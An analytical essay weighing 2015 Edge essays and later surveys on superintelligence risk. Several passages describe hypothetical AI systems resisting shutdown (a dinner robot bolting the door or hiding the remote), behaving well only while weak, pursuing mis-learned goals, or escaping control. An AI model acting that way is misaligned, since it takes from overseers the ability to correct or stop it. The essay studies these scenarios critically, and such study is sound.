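AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest edition of the survey, from 2024, and sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Forecasts had already moved much earlier in the previous edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. That edition gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey had.

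### What essays and surveys can each show

The collection can't show a change of this kind, because Brockman asked the question only once. It also can't show how common an opinion was, even among scientists, because the contributors weren't a random sample of any group. If 30 essays called the takeover scenario absurd, that number would reflect Brockman's choice of contributors as well as the merits of the scenario. It is just as hard to interpret an essay that doesn't mention the danger. A contributor who wrote about handwriting or marshes may have thought the danger negligible, or may have thought that others would cover it.

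A survey can test whether answers depend on a question's wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that its 2023 survey asked about extinction, or something as bad, in four ways. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may be biased by including too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

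A survey is worse at finding out why people believe what they do. A respondent who gives a bad outcome a 5% chance may think that machines will never be that capable, that clever machines will be kind, or that regulators will step in, and the survey would record the same number. Respondents also had to choose from a fixed set of answers, and in 2016 a third of them said they had thought about the arrival of such machines only a little or very little.

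An essay writer has to give reasons, and readers can check them. They can judge Pinker's argument about alpha males, for example, regardless of how many people share it. Essays also show which argument a writer thinks he is rejecting, as Smolin's remark about Moore's law did. And they can include people who think the question itself is a mistake. Brockman could print Freeman Dyson's dismissal, whereas Müller and Bostrom could only count Dreyfus among those who had not replied, because he sent back no usable answer.

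## What did the contributors who were worried argue?

Eight contributors made most of the arguments for worrying about AI: Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Russell, Bostrom, Tegmark, Tallinn, Rees, and Sam Harris, a neuroscientist best known for his books against religion. They all thought that smarter-than-human machines deserved attention in 2015, even if nobody would build one for decades or centuries. They disagreed about what was likely to go wrong and whether people could control such a machine.

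Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight unconnected people would be. MIRI lists Omohundro, Russell and Tallinn as advisors and Yudkowsky as a researcher. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge counted Russell, Tegmark, Bostrom and Rees among its advisors. Only Harris appears on neither list. But Alison Gopnik also advised CSER, and she wrote about how far AI still had to go to match a small child, so affiliation didn't determine what a contributor would say.

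### Why a clever machine might have the wrong goals

Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, starts from a theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and others developed for economics in the 1940s. The theory gives a procedure for finding the best action for any goal, but running it takes too much computing power, so AI systems approximate it. Omohundro expected the next generation of systems to rewrite their own software and improve rapidly. He thought they would then show the tendencies, now called "rational drives", that he had described in his chess robot, and would also seek money. He writes that a study of such systems "shows" this, but the study was theoretical, since nobody in 2015 had such a system to observe.

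The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel took the opposite view in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015). He wrote that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers don't mind being switched off. Omohundro could accept this, since his chess robot avoids being unplugged without minding anything.

Omohundro also rejects the idea that intelligent systems will become ethical by themselves, because in a rational system the goals are completely separate from the reasoning. Unlike the other worried contributors, he concludes from this that people who intend harm can take a beneficial system and give it harmful goals. He adds that goals such as seizing resources or destroying other agents are easy to specify.

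Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, argues that more intelligence would not supply good goals. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume pointed out that writers often jump from how the world is to how it ought to be without justifying the step. Yudkowsky applies this point to minds, whose beliefs describe the world and whose preferences rank possible outcomes. The ranking contains information that the beliefs do not. Suppose one mind prefers a galaxy full of strange, happy civilizations to a galaxy of paperclips. We can trace that preference to wherever it entered the mind, and imagine a second mind in which it is reversed at that point. The second mind could know just as much and plan just as well, but it would prefer the paperclips.

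This shows at most that such a mind is possible, and only if someone could reverse a mind's preferences without damaging the rest of it. Hume's point was about arguments, not about how minds work. A philosopher who thinks that really understanding a moral truth makes you want to act on it would say the second mind has lost some understanding along with its preference.

Yudkowsky then describes how well-meaning engineers could end up with the wrong machine. They show a program many scenes and label the ones with happy, smiling people as valuable. The program looks for a rule that picks out those scenes, and at least two rules fit: that people are happy, and that smile shapes are present. While the program is weak, it can produce more smile shapes only by making people smile, so it does the same thing under either rule. Its makers see cheerful people and conclude that their method works. Later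 the program becomes capable enough to build molecule-sized smiley faces, which take far less matter than smiling people. If it learned the second rule, it then fills the universe with them.

The early success misleads the makers because none of their tests could distinguish between the two rules, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Unlike the paperclip program, which behaves well while it is weak because it expects to lose a fight, the smile program isn't hiding anything, but its makers are just as wrong about it.

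The danger depends on how quickly the program improves. A moderately clever one might start by printing posters of grinning faces, and its makers would notice and correct the rule. Yudkowsky thought that people "may have to get it right the first time", which would be true if the program passed through that stage too fast for anyone to react, or if fixing the posters left a subtler error in place. Bostrom also expected AI to go from human level to superintelligence faster than it would get from the machines of 2015 to human level. Neither of them argued for this speed in his essay, and many of the skeptics doubted it.

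### Teaching a machine what people value

In his Edge essay, Russell argues that AI researchers have chosen the wrong aim, because being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions. Researchers take a goal as given and build a machine that pursues it as well as possible. If the result is terrible, they say the decisions were excellent and only the goal was wrong. Russell points out that nobody would accept this excuse from him. We expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works, and he thinks we should expect the same of machines.

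One method he suggests is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a score and learns to behave in ways that raise it. In the inverse version, the program watches someone behave and works out what score that person seems to be trying to raise. In Russell's example, a household robot that sees its owner make coffee in the morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The robot learns what its owner wants and acts accordingly, without coming to want coffee itself.

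Russell did not think this would be easy, because people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and their values vary from place to place. A robot watching a man who has tried five times to quit smoking might conclude that he really values cigarettes. Russell also admitted that researchers did not yet understand how much more dangerous a small error in a machine's values might become as the machine grew more capable. Yudkowsky's smile program is an example of such an error.

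Russell nevertheless gives five reasons for optimism. The first is that there is a vast record of what people have done and, more importantly, of what others thought about it. That would help with the smoker, because the record includes many expressions of regret. The second is that machines can share what they learn about any values people have in common. The third is that companies have a strong incentive to solve the problem, because household robots and self-driving cars will need a good deal of the human value system. The fourth is that learning human values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.

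The third reason helps less than it may seem to. A company needs its robot to behave well in customers' kitchens, and the smile program would have passed a test like that. The fourth reason is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about Hume. What people value is a fact about people, so a clever machine could learn it like any other fact. The gap Hume described comes afterwards, when someone has to make the machine act on what it has learned.

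Russell's fifth reason is a design proposal. The makers would give the machine a very broad range of guesses about what people might value and make it averse to risk. Before taking any serious action, it would talk with us at length and study our literature and history. Suppose the smile program assigns a 99% chance to people valuing smile shapes and a 1% chance to their valuing happiness. Covering the planet with tiny faces would gain 1,000 points in the first case and lose 1,000,000 in the second. The expected value is 990 minus 10,000, or −9,010, so even a program that is nearly sure of the wrong answer would hold off and ask. If it had assigned happiness a zero chance, it would have gone ahead, and no later evidence could have raised that estimate. The makers therefore have to include the right answer among the guesses, which may be difficult if they don't know what it is.

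Russell later made uncertainty central to his proposal. In an article for *The New York Times*, Russell (2019) recommends that we stop building machines to achieve their own objectives, and call a machine beneficial to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve ours. Because those objectives are in eight billion people, the machine will always be uncertain about them, which gives it a reason not to resist being switched off. A paperclip program would treat a person reaching for the off switch as an obstacle, but a machine that is unsure what people want can take this as evidence that it has made a mistake. That reason gets weaker as the machine becomes more confident, even when its confidence is misplaced. In 2019 Russell was still urging his field to adopt the idea.

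### Could people control it?

Omohundro rejects the fear that intelligent systems will become too powerful to control, arguing that they must still obey the laws of physics and mathematics. He cites an analysis by Seth Lloyd, a physicist and computer scientist who also wrote for the collection, of how much computing the universe could have done. According to Omohundro, even the whole universe, working as a quantum computer since the Big Bang, could not have found a hard 500-bit cryptographic key.

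Omohundro's arithmetic needs a correction. Lloyd's limit is about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. A 500-bit key has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible values, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, so trying them one by one would indeed take far too many steps. But a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm needs only about the square root of that number, roughly 10⁷⁵, which is well within the limit. A 1,000-bit key would need about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ steps even with Grover's algorithm, so Omohundro's general point, that there are locks no machine could ever open by guessing, holds if the key is longer.

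A machine doesn't have to guess the key if a person hands it over or the software around the lock has a flaw. Omohundro acknowledges the software problem. He calls existing computer systems "woefully inadequate" and asks for new software that people can mathematically prove is correct and secure. He hopes to build it partly with encryption that resists quantum computers and contracts that a shared ledger carries out automatically. He also wants to put human values into the machines' goals and to create laws and economic rules that reward good behavior. But a proof of correctness shows only that software meets its specification, and the makers Yudkowsky describes wrote the wrong specification. Omohundro's infrastructure might contain someone else's harmful AI, but it would not show anyone how to write a good goal.

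Omohundro finds encouragement in human history. There have been at least 27 species of humans, and he thinks ours survived because we learned to restrain our individual drives and cooperate. He offers no evidence for this. Even if he is right, we cooperated mostly with one another and the other species are gone, which is not an encouraging precedent for humans facing more capable machines.

Harris (2015) was far more pessimistic about control. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, he asks readers to imagine a computer no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT, but a million times faster. In a week it would do about 20,000 years of intellectual work. He asks how likely it is that such a machine would remain "content to take direction from us". The arithmetic is right, but research also requires experiments, and one that takes a month would still take a month. By asking whether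 the machine would remain "content", Harris also assumes that it might come to resent its orders. Omohundro's drives would have given him a better reason to doubt that we could control it, because they require no resentment.

Two other comparisons make the same case. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, notes that humans control tigers because we are smarter, not stronger, and concludes that we might lose control if we were no longer the smartest. Russell wrote in 2019 that saying we can always switch the machines off is like saying we can always play better moves than a superhuman chess program. Both comparisons leave out an advantage people have, which is that engineers can decide what a machine is connected to before they turn it on. Tigers did not design humans, and a chess player can't change the rules before the game. Dietterich relied on this advantage when he proposed limiting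 a system's resources. But the comparisons do show that the advantage would not last if people kept giving the machine more access.

Bostrom was the least sure of the worried contributors. He thought the chance of a good outcome depended mainly on how hard the problem was, and recent work suggested it was harder than people had supposed. But he accepted that there might be an easy solution, or that things might go well without any special effort. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote that nobody had proposed a full solution "even in principle".

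### Trouble with an obedient machine

Harris also considers a machine that does exactly what its makers intend. In a version that The Daily Beast reprinted, Harris argues that the machine would soon free people from most work, including intellectual work, and that no law of economics guarantees them new jobs. If its owners did not share the benefits, a few people would become unimaginably rich and "the rest would be free to starve". Harris also thinks that if Russia or China heard even a rumor that a Silicon Valley company was about to build a machine that could wage war better than any army, they might act before it was finished.

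He calls chaos a "probable outcome" even in this best case. His argument shows that chaos is possible, but not that it is probable. Governments could tax the owners or negotiate with their rivals, and he gives no reason to expect them to fail. He is right about the ownership problem, though, and solving the value-loading problem would not fix it.

Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, imagined a "hyper computer" that would let its controller dominate international finance and strategy. He saw this as a modest extension of what hedge funds already did with computers. Omohundro listed autonomous missiles, military drones, robot submarines and high-frequency trading systems from 2014 alone, and expected arms races to push developers into using such systems too early.

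Harris then asked whose values an obedient machine should follow, and whether everyone should get a vote. Russell's proposal raises the same question, since a robot that learns conflicting preferences from two owners still has to choose between them. Harris feared that a small group would make the choice for everyone, and pictured ten young men drinking Red Bull and wondering whether to flip a switch. He thought AI was worse than synthetic biology in that its most powerful method, letting a system improve itself, is also the riskiest, while the most dangerous innovations in synthetic biology are not the most tempting.

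His essay ends without proposing a remedy. In a later talk, according to Player.One's *Ted Talk*, he called for something like a Manhattan Project for AI, to work out how to avoid an arms race and build the machine in line with human interests. He assumed somebody would build it anyway.

### How much time was there?

Rees wrote that people disagreed about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel" of AI, and that the more cautious among them expected the change to take centuries. This was not true of all the contributors. Pinker and Wissner-Gross denied that a more intelligent machine would be inclined to do harm, whenever it arrived.

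The other worried contributors mostly avoided predicting a date. Bostrom said that we had little information about how far off superintelligence was, so we should spread our probabilities over a wide range of dates. Tegmark reported that most AI researchers at his institute's conference in January put the odds of human-level machines within our lifetimes above 50%, though attendees of an AI safety conference were not a random sample of researchers. Yudkowsky wrote that people could worry about superintelligence without expecting it soon. He borrowed a comparison from Russell, that if a more advanced alien civilization sent a message saying it would arrive in sixty years, nobody would shrug, especially not people with children. The comparison assumes that the aliens are certainly coming, and some skeptics doubted that superintelligence was. But it does answer those who thought a distant date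 was enough reason to do nothing.

In his essay, Russell repeated his story of how Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day of Rutherford dismissing atomic power. He did not mention that almost twelve years passed between that idea and the first nuclear test. There may therefore still be years to prepare after an expert's denial has become worthless.

Tallinn (2015), in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, takes his example of preparation from the same history. He describes LA-602, a report by Manhattan Project scientists on whether a nuclear explosion could burn up the atmosphere. He calls it the first piece of research on existential risk and dates it to six months before the first test. He got the date wrong. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, the year after the test. But he was right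 that the scientists had checked first. The physicist Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said that they had done the calculations and ruled out the danger before the test.

The physicists knew from theory what to calculate. A fire in the atmosphere would spread only if the burning air produced energy faster than it lost it as radiation, and they found that the losses were always greater. Researchers who worried about AI had no such theory. Bostrom's formula for an intelligence explosion also compares two quantities, but nobody could measure either of them. Tallinn partly acknowledged the difference. He called AI a "meta-technology", one that can develop other technologies, and said this complicates the analysis. He still wanted researchers to check the risks in advance, but he did not say what calculation would reassure them.

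Bostrom had a more practical reason to start research on control early. It would make some progress on the problem and also bring talented people into the field before the nature of the challenge became clear. He thought the field most needed mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and perhaps philosophers. Yudkowsky argued that existing AI was too weak to show most of the problems researchers expected, so nobody could test a solution. Bostrom's reason partly answers this, because the people who had worked on early solutions would be available even if those solutions turned out to be useless. They would be less help, though, if the early work had taught them the wrong approach.

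Rees looked further ahead than the others. He wrote that biological brains may already be near their limits of size and processing power, but that computers have no such limits and would do better in space than on Earth. Over billions of years, machines would do nearly all the thinking, and human thought would be a "transient and primitive precursor" to theirs. He mentioned that a machine may have goals "utterly orthogonal to human wishes", but he did not treat the replacement of human minds as a disaster. Tegmark's answer to people who say that humans deserve to be replaced was to ask any parent how they would feel about someone replacing their child with a machine. Yudkowsky did not think that machines should serve people forever, so he might have welcomed the future Rees described. But he thought that machine successors could fill the universe with strange, happy minds or with paperclips,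 and that their intelligence alone would not decide which.

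## Does fear of AI rest on imagining machines as people?

Steven Pinker agreed with Yudkowsky that a mind's intelligence does not determine what it wants, but he found this reassuring. He thought people fear thinking machines because they picture them as clever, ambitious men who want to be in charge. Several other contributors raised similar objections, which Omohundro had also heard at his lectures.

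Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accepts that a machine could in principle match or surpass the human mind. He bases this on a modern form of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's remark that "Reasoning is but reckoning", in which beliefs are a kind of information, thinking is a kind of computation, and motivation is a kind of feedback and control. He doubts that anyone will build such a machine, mainly because it would not be profitable. The inventors of the car did not have to copy the horse, and an AI that drives cars or predicts epidemics can be profitable without copying human abilities it doesn't need, such as finding a mate or avoiding rotten meat. He thinks the fear of computers running amok is closer to the Y2K bug, the date fault that people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000, than to the Manhattan Project.

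His argument about motives takes up one paragraph. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. A machine would try to take control from people only if it had a desire for power.
2. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it does not supply the goal.
3. People desire power because natural selection gave some of them that desire.
4. Machines will not go through natural selection, and their makers will have no reason to build the desire in.
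5. So an intelligent machine will not try to take control from people.

Pinker asks why a machine would want to disable its safeguards, and answers that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". That answers the question only if nothing but a domineering character could make a machine disable them, a premise he never states.

He also explains why he thinks people are afraid, which is separate from the argument. Even if his explanation is correct, it would not show that the fear is unfounded, just as a man who fears his neighbor's dog because of a film he saw as a child may still be right that the dog is dangerous.

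Pinker's complaint that people imagine machines as human fits some of those who worry about AI. The computer designer Daniel Hillis wrote, in a passage that MIRI excerpts, that our thinking machines will be like us, "ambitious, hungry for power". He specified physical and computational power, which sounds closer to Omohundro's account of resources than to politics, but "ambitious" and "like us" are exactly what Pinker was complaining about. Harris's question about whether a fast computer would stay "content" has the same fault. The complaint does not fit Bostrom, who also warned against imagining machines as human, or Tallinn, who complained that AI safety was hard to explain because people have poor intuitions about nonhuman minds. Hopeful contributors projected human traits as well. Wissner-Gross expected freedom-seeking machines to have "great empathy for humans", but intelligence does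 not produce empathy any more than it produces a wish to rule.

### Does ambition require evolution?

Pinker's account of where human ambition comes from had plenty of support in the collection. Pagel, the evolutionary biologist, held that only things that want to survive or reproduce have self-interest. In *Directionless Intelligence*, Edward Slingerland (2015), whom Edge lists as a professor of Asian studies, likewise traced our desires "to win, to dominate, and to control" to natural selection, which shaped us to get our genes into the next generation. In his view, any direction in a machine's intelligence would have to come from outside it.

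S. Abbas Raza (2015), founder of the website 3 Quarks Daily, gives the most careful version of this argument in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*. He asks how an AI could come to have purposes of its own, and considers two ways of building one. In one, engineers write separate programs for tasks that human minds perform, such as playing chess or composing music, and then join them. They would also have to program the AI's values, so they would choose what it "wants". Raza thought they could easily stop it from changing its basic imperatives with something like a fuller version of the novelist Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics.

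Researchers might instead work out how the brain functions and reproduce it in silicon. Raza thinks this would not give an AI human desires, even though the copy would include the brain's emotional centers, because our brains evolved to serve our bodies and an AI would need very different things to survive. To get desires of its own, it would have to go through a long process of reproduction, variation and selection. So we end up choosing its values whichever way we build it.

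His reasoning about the copied brain is weak. Someone who has lost the use of most of his body can still be vain or ambitious, so it is hard to see why an accurate copy of an ambitious man's brain would lose that ambition when moved to a machine. The copy would be a machine with evolved human motives, which Slingerland said would be "scary as hell". Bostrom's book lists emulated brains among the routes to superintelligence.

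Raza's argument is stronger for ordinary programs, but he assumes that a machine whose values we choose will have the values we meant. The makers of Yudkowsky's smile program chose its training examples, but the program ended up with a goal that none of them had chosen. Also, if the makers of a machine worded an unalterable imperative badly, they would be unable to correct it.

In *Self-Aware AI? Not in 1,000 Years!*, the journalist Rolf Dobelli (2015) distinguishes AI that extends human thinking, which will "happily perform the functions we set them up to do", from truly alien thinking, which could be dangerous but could arise only through real evolution. Getting from complex cells to human thought took about 2 billion years and a large part of the Earth's living matter. He reckons that repeating this in silicon would take 10³⁰ cell-sized processors competing all over the globe, and he doubts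 that they would evolve more than a hundred or a thousand times faster than living things. At a thousand times faster, the process would take 2 million years, and he settles on roughly a million.

He admits that this is a back-of-the-envelope calculation and that he might be wrong. The bigger problem is that it estimates how long a rerun of evolution would take, which nobody was proposing. His answer to people who expect to design such a mind directly is the chemist Leslie Orgel's maxim that evolution is smarter than you are. But an alien goal doesn't require a great designer. In Yudkowsky's example, a careless set of labels leads to the goal of filling the universe with tiny smiley faces.

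Blackmore (2015), a psychologist who studies memes (ideas and habits that spread by copying), argued that machines had already begun to evolve. She held that memes had taken over our brains and redesigned them, and that a new replicator was now doing the same to digital machinery. She was impatient with people who see themselves as the intelligent designers of it all. If she is right, Raza cannot simply assume that AI will escape Darwinian evolution. But under her theory, whatever gets copied most spreads, and things without ambitions, such as catchy tunes, can spread this way.

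In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich later examined how far the evolutionary argument goes. They argue that even a ruthless market might not favor selfish machines, because people do much of the selecting when companies compete to sell AI, and people can select for docility and obedience, as they did with domestic animals. They make an exception for AIs that go "feral" and reproduce without human supervision, which they think could be gravely dangerous. In a popular version of the argument, they say that whether to be terrified of such a machine depends on whether natural selection produced it.

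This improves on Pinker's argument by specifying when the comforting conclusion would fail. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe, so a dog that merely seems gentle will pass the test. Both the 2015 essays and this later one also assume that a machine that did not evolve has no other reason to seek control, which Bostrom denies.

### Whose aims would the machine have?

Even if evolution doesn't give machines harmful aims, someone might build them in on purpose. The roboticist Joshua Bongard thought the danger would depend on how much leeway we give machines in fulfilling the goals we set. He imagined one machine told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt, another told to teach a worker who has lost his job, and a third told to "survive, reproduce, and improve the best way possible". He thought the third would teach us the most about how minds can differ, but would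 probably leave us very little time to learn from it. He wrote that researchers would sooner or later discover how to make all three. Pinker therefore can't assume that nobody would have a reason to build a machine that seeks its own survival, since curiosity would be reason enough.

Pinker discusses a malevolent person who designs robots for mass destruction. This person would need a thirst for pointless murder, technical brilliance and a team of recruits who kept perfect secrecy. The plan would also have to survive detection, betrayal, blunders and bad luck. Pinker gives no figures, but his reasoning is that each added obstacle makes success less likely. For example, if a plot faced five independent obstacles and each stopped half of all such plots, only one in 32 would succeed.

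That argument is a fair reply to some thrillers, but it assumes the villain needs a team, and capable machines could do much of the team's work. The obstacles also apply only to secret plots by people who want destruction. Slingerland, too, thought the danger lay in people with access to powerful AI. He took comfort that "smart primates with nuclear weapons" were just as scary and that we had survived them so far. This is weak comfort, since nobody could have written that if we had not survived.

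The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach accepted Pinker's premise almost word for word but was much less relaxed. Bach (2015), in *The Age Of The New Machines*, calls intelligence "a toolbox to reach a given goal" and attributes our desires for self-preservation and power to primate evolution. He expected AI to replace administrators, scientists, military strategists and eventually AI programmers, at which point it could improve itself and outperform people in every respect. He did not think this would happen instantly. He thought that once such machines were feasible, they would be fairly cheap, and every large company and government would have to use them or risk extinction.

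Bach thought the machines' motives would then be those of the organizations using them, "at least initially". AI could make a company with a harmful business model truly dangerous, but it could also help an organization that is trying to improve people's lives. He thought our societies produce unsustainably and waste resources, and that AI could make their destructive tendencies more efficient. He therefore saw building benevolent AI as closely tied to building a society that gives its members the right motives. This scenario requires no villain and no secrecy, so Pinker's chain of unlikely events does not apply.

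Bach says little about what happens after "initially", but Hillis described one possibility. He wrote that we designed governments and corporations to serve us, and that over time they developed goals that never exactly match what their designers intended. If companies can depart from their founders' intentions, their machines could depart from the companies' intentions in the same way. This would require only imperfect design, not an evolved lust for power.

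### One premise, two conclusions

Pinker states the orthogonality thesis when he writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself" and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." Bostrom and Yudkowsky would agree, but they thought the point was a reason for alarm, while Pinker thought it showed that the alarm was silly.

Pinker and Bostrom both separate intelligence from goals. Pinker infers that we have no reason to expect a clever machine to want to rule us, while Bostrom infers that we have no reason to expect it to care about us. The inferences are equally good, and both conclusions can be true of the same machine. The paperclip program, for example, has no wish to dominate or spare anyone. So separating intelligence from goals can't settle whether we should worry. We would also need to know what such a machine would do when people got in its way.

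The instrumental convergence thesis supplies an answer, and a household robot is a good test case because the computer scientist Roger Schank used one to show how harmless AI would be. In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, Schank (2015) writes that if we could build a machine able to "walk, talk, and chew gum", people would first want it as a servant. He argues that we need not worry about it forming a union with other robots, since nobody would have a reason to build in that ability. Human servants are sometimes annoying, he says, because they have human needs, which computers lack.

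Schank did not expect to see even the servant soon. A year earlier he had written for Edge, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that a robot just like a person would never exist and that nobody had tried to make one. His evidence in 2015 was IBM's quiz-playing program Watson. Asked about the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, who won a gymnastics gold medal in 1904, Watson answered "What is a leg?", but the oddity was that Eyser was missing a leg. Schank thought the program had no idea why a one-legged gymnast was odd.

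Suppose someone builds the servant anyway, and it plans well. It scores 1 point if dinner is on the table at seven and 0 otherwise, and it has a 95% chance of success if it keeps working. At half past six its owner decides to order pizza and comes to switch it off. Its expected score is 0.95 if it bolts the kitchen door and 0 if it lets him switch it off, so it bolts the door.

The obvious fix is to subtract a point when the robot disobeys an order to stop. Bolting the door then scores 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, which is worse than the 0 for stopping, so the robot stops. But at six o'clock, before anyone has given an order, it could hide the remote control. No order would then reach it, so it would avoid the penalty and could expect the full 0.95. Its makers could add a penalty for hiding things, but they would then have to anticipate its next trick. The robot resists its owner because his order would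 prevent dinner. It does so without human needs, resentment of him or any interest in other robots.

Pinker's opening step leaves out this reason for taking control. It also answers a question that Slingerland thought unanswerable, "Why on earth would an AI system want to take over the world?" Slingerland compares AI to a really powerful, versatile screwdriver, and notes that nobody worries about advanced screwdrivers overthrowing their masters. He says AI systems do not want to vacuum our living rooms; we want them to, and we build these "wants" into them. The argument for danger requires only these built-in wants, since the robot bolts the door in pursuit of a goal its owner gave it.

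The comparison is right about many machines, however. A screwdriver chooses nothing, and any kitchen robot that people could build in 2015 would choose only among recipes or arm movements. It could not bolt the door in order to stay on, because it could not represent that plan, let alone predict what its owner was about to do. The trouble comes only when a machine considers a wide range of actions, including actions that affect people, and can foresee their results well enough to pick the useful ones. Such a machine is neither a tool nor an organism, the two options Slingerland offers. Pinker, Schank and Slingerland may still have been right in 2015 about how close anyone was to building one, whatever we think about motives.

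Pinker also found it telling that prophets of doom rarely imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but "with no desire to annihilate innocents or dominate the civilization". This is a good joke about the prophets, but it gives no reason to relax. By his own argument, goals are extraneous to intelligence, so a machine has no more reason to develop a woman's attitudes than a man's. The dinner robot also shows that a machine can be dangerous without any desire to annihilate or dominate.

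Pinker made the point again years later in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, objecting to the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In the discussion thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, some admirers of his books were dismayed that he had argued about AI for years without showing that he knew of instrumental convergence. One of them thought he might never have read about it.

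Others find anthropomorphism in the words used to describe machines, rather than in the motives attributed to them. Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, argues that sentences about such machines can read coherently and still mean nothing, like the linguist Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." This may be a fair complaint about some writing on superintelligent minds. It has less force against the dinner robot, because we can describe everything the robot does by its options and their expected scores, with "want" only as an abbreviation.

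### Table saws and screwdrivers

Muehlhauser said in November 2014 that Pinker had missed instrumental convergence, and he was mostly right. But Pinker's January 2015 essay does consider a machine that pursues one programmed goal, such as obtaining energy, so cleverly that it overrides other goals, such as human safety. This machine has no alpha-male drive to dominate. The case is close to what Bostrom and Russell feared, so it is unfair to say that Pinker attacked only movie robots.

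He does treat seizing energy as something that programmers put in. On Bostrom's account, the paperclip program would have a use for more energy even if no one had mentioned energy to it, so engineers who checked its goals for dangerous ones would find nothing to remove.

Pinker answered that engineers will build in safeguards as they go. He thought this would take only the common sense that went into food processors, table saws, space heaters and cars, not "rules of robotics" or a new moral philosophy. In his view, the worry wrongly assumes that AI will arrive faster than we can design precautions. He described progress as "hype-defyingly slow" and said people will be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

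This is the strongest argument in the essay, and it doesn't depend on where ambition comes from. If it is correct, we can accept everything Bostrom says about convergence and still expect engineers to find the bolted door and fix the program, repeating the process many times before they sell the dinner robot. Most technologies did become safer in this way. The argument also explains why Pinker felt no need to search for every possible motive a machine might have.

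The answer assumes that dangerous behavior shows up while the machine is still weak enough to correct. A table saw can't behave differently during a safety test than it does in use. The smile program and the tame paperclip program would pass the test because they behave well until they are powerful. Feedback from forty versions helps only if the last version's faults were visible in the earlier ones.

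Pinker's argument also assumes that accidents will be small. Engineers made cars safer partly by learning from crashes over many decades, and no single crash threatened everyone. Pinker could reply that early AI accidents will be small too, since early AI will be weak, and this seems likely if AI develops slowly. The argument also requires that the people who can fix the machine be willing to do so. A company that finds a fault has to stop and repair it while its competitors carry on, and the companies Bach describes, which had to adopt AI or disappear, might not feel able to wait.

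Most of all, Pinker's answer assumes that progress will stay slow. He argues that human-level AI has always been "15-to-25 years away" and that many recent advances have shallow roots. He concedes that experts have comically dismissed technologies that soon arrived, but notes that others promised nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities. He is right that experts have erred in both directions, but that is a reason to be unsure how much time there is, and he concludes that there is plenty.

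## Why did some contributors doubt that a runaway superintelligence could arise?

Pinker gave little technical support for his belief that progress would stay slow, but several computer scientists and engineers in the collection offered more. Their doubts were not only about timing. Some thought the methods of 2015 were too narrow to produce a general intelligence, or that progress would level off. Others thought intelligence brings less power than Good supposed, or that engineers could stop an intelligence explosion before it began.

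*Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) divides the case for risk into three claims. There is a substantial chance that we will create human-level AI before 2100. If we do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. And an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value. A critic could defeat this case by showing that such machines are impossible, that they would be too weak to do much damage, or that people would reliably control them. Showing that they are decades away is not enough, since a machine built in 2090 would fit all three claims. The limits of the machines of 2015 don't help the critic much either, since Bostrom himself called them "currently very bad at thinking" except in narrow domains.

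### Performance and competence

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, warns against assuming that a program that performs a task well has the wider competence we rightly expect of a person who can do it. By 2014 programs could write captions for photographs much better than researchers would have predicted five years before. If a woman says that a photograph shows a baby with a stuffed toy, we can assume that she could point to the baby and would have some idea how to pick it up. A program that writes the same caption lacks this wider competence.

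The program Brooks describes gives each pixel in a picture a probability of belonging to a baby. It can't tell that pixels at opposite edges of the picture cannot both belong to the baby. It may have learned to detect something like an eye and something like a foot, but not where feet can be in relation to eyes, so it could mistake a collage of baby parts for a baby, though a person would at once see a grotesque collage. The program would also be useless to a robot that had to feed the baby or change its diaper. Brooks makes a similar point about chess programs. Dozens of programs that ran on laptops had higher rankings than any human had ever achieved, but they could not explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with worse options, and they could help human learners only by playing against them.

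This is a sound warning against judging a machine by one impressive demonstration. Brooks has repeated it since, most recently about humanoid robots, in remarks to Scientific American that MIT News quotes. The psychologist Gary Marcus took a similar view in his Edge essay. He noted that translation programs could not answer basic questions about what they had just translated, and he thought that ever more data was not bringing researchers appreciably closer to machines with common sense.

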